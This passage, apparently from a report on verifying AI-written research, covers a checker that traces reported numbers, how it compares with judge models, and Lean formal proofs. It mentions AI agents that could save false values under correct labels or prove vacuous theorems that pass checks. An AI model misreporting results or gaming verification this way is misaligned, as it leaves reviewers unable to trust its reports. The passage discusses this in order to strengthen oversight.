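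Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%), so certification is good evidence that a number belongs where the paper puts it. But the checker certified only about 23% of all the results they examined, and annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. A reader who treated uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right, so a person still has to check them.

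Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker recognised about half. But Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers (36%), compared with 7 (13%) for the checker. In the claims set aside for comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. A developer could accept the numbers the checker certifies, use a model to sort the rest, and have people review those that remain doubtful.

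The checker can also reveal differences that a judge model misses. Across 99 papers, it certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6-Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 was among the seven, at 14%, although the judge, which looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, had rated its integrity highly. Of 14 uncertified numbers from Opus 5.5 that were reviewed manually, some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were calculations that the agent had made while writing and never saved. The low figure may reflect untidy records more than wrong results. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring agents to save every reported number under a descriptive label.

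That requirement would not stop an agent from saving a false value under the right label, because the checker doesn't test whether the values in the result files are true. Rerunning the experiment would expose a false value, but would take far more resources. A number can also be traceable even if the experiment is unsound, because the checker can't test the assumptions behind the experiment.

### What a formal proof settles

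Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts only steps that follow from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The outcome does not depend on how persuasive the surrounding prose is, or on whether the author is honest, confident or human.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. About 45% of them, or some 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If a theorem's code passes, a reader doesn't need the model's opinion of its own proof, and reviewers don't have to search the argument for gaps. The other 400 or so manuscripts still depended on ordinary checking by people or models.

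Formal checking prevents mistakes like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty step, but not necessarily the two papers that depended on it. An author can state a theorem in the form "if the earlier result holds, then this follows", and the proof can be valid even if the earlier result is false. The formal statement would at least show the assumption, and Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses.

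Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose an agent proves that no model that passes its test ever lies, but defines passing so strictly that no model could pass. The proof is valid, but the theorem gives no information about any real model. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the definitions, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof. Formal checking also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or whether the paper credits earlier work.

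Formal checks can make flags more useful, even when they expose no flaws directly, by reducing the number of papers that need a reviewer. In the earlier example, suppose such checks clear 45 of the 70 sound papers, including their definitions. The remaining 55 papers include all 30 flawed ones, so reviewing 20 at random finds 10.9 flawed papers on average instead of 6. If the agents still flag 60% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones, reviewing 20 flagged papers finds 17.6 on average instead of 14.4.

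Reviewers would still have to check most safety research. An agent could formally prove that its formula for the margin of error is correct, but it couldn't prove from definitions alone that a particular model answered the 400 questions as it would in ordinary use. Showing that takes an experiment, and people have to judge whether the experiment was good.
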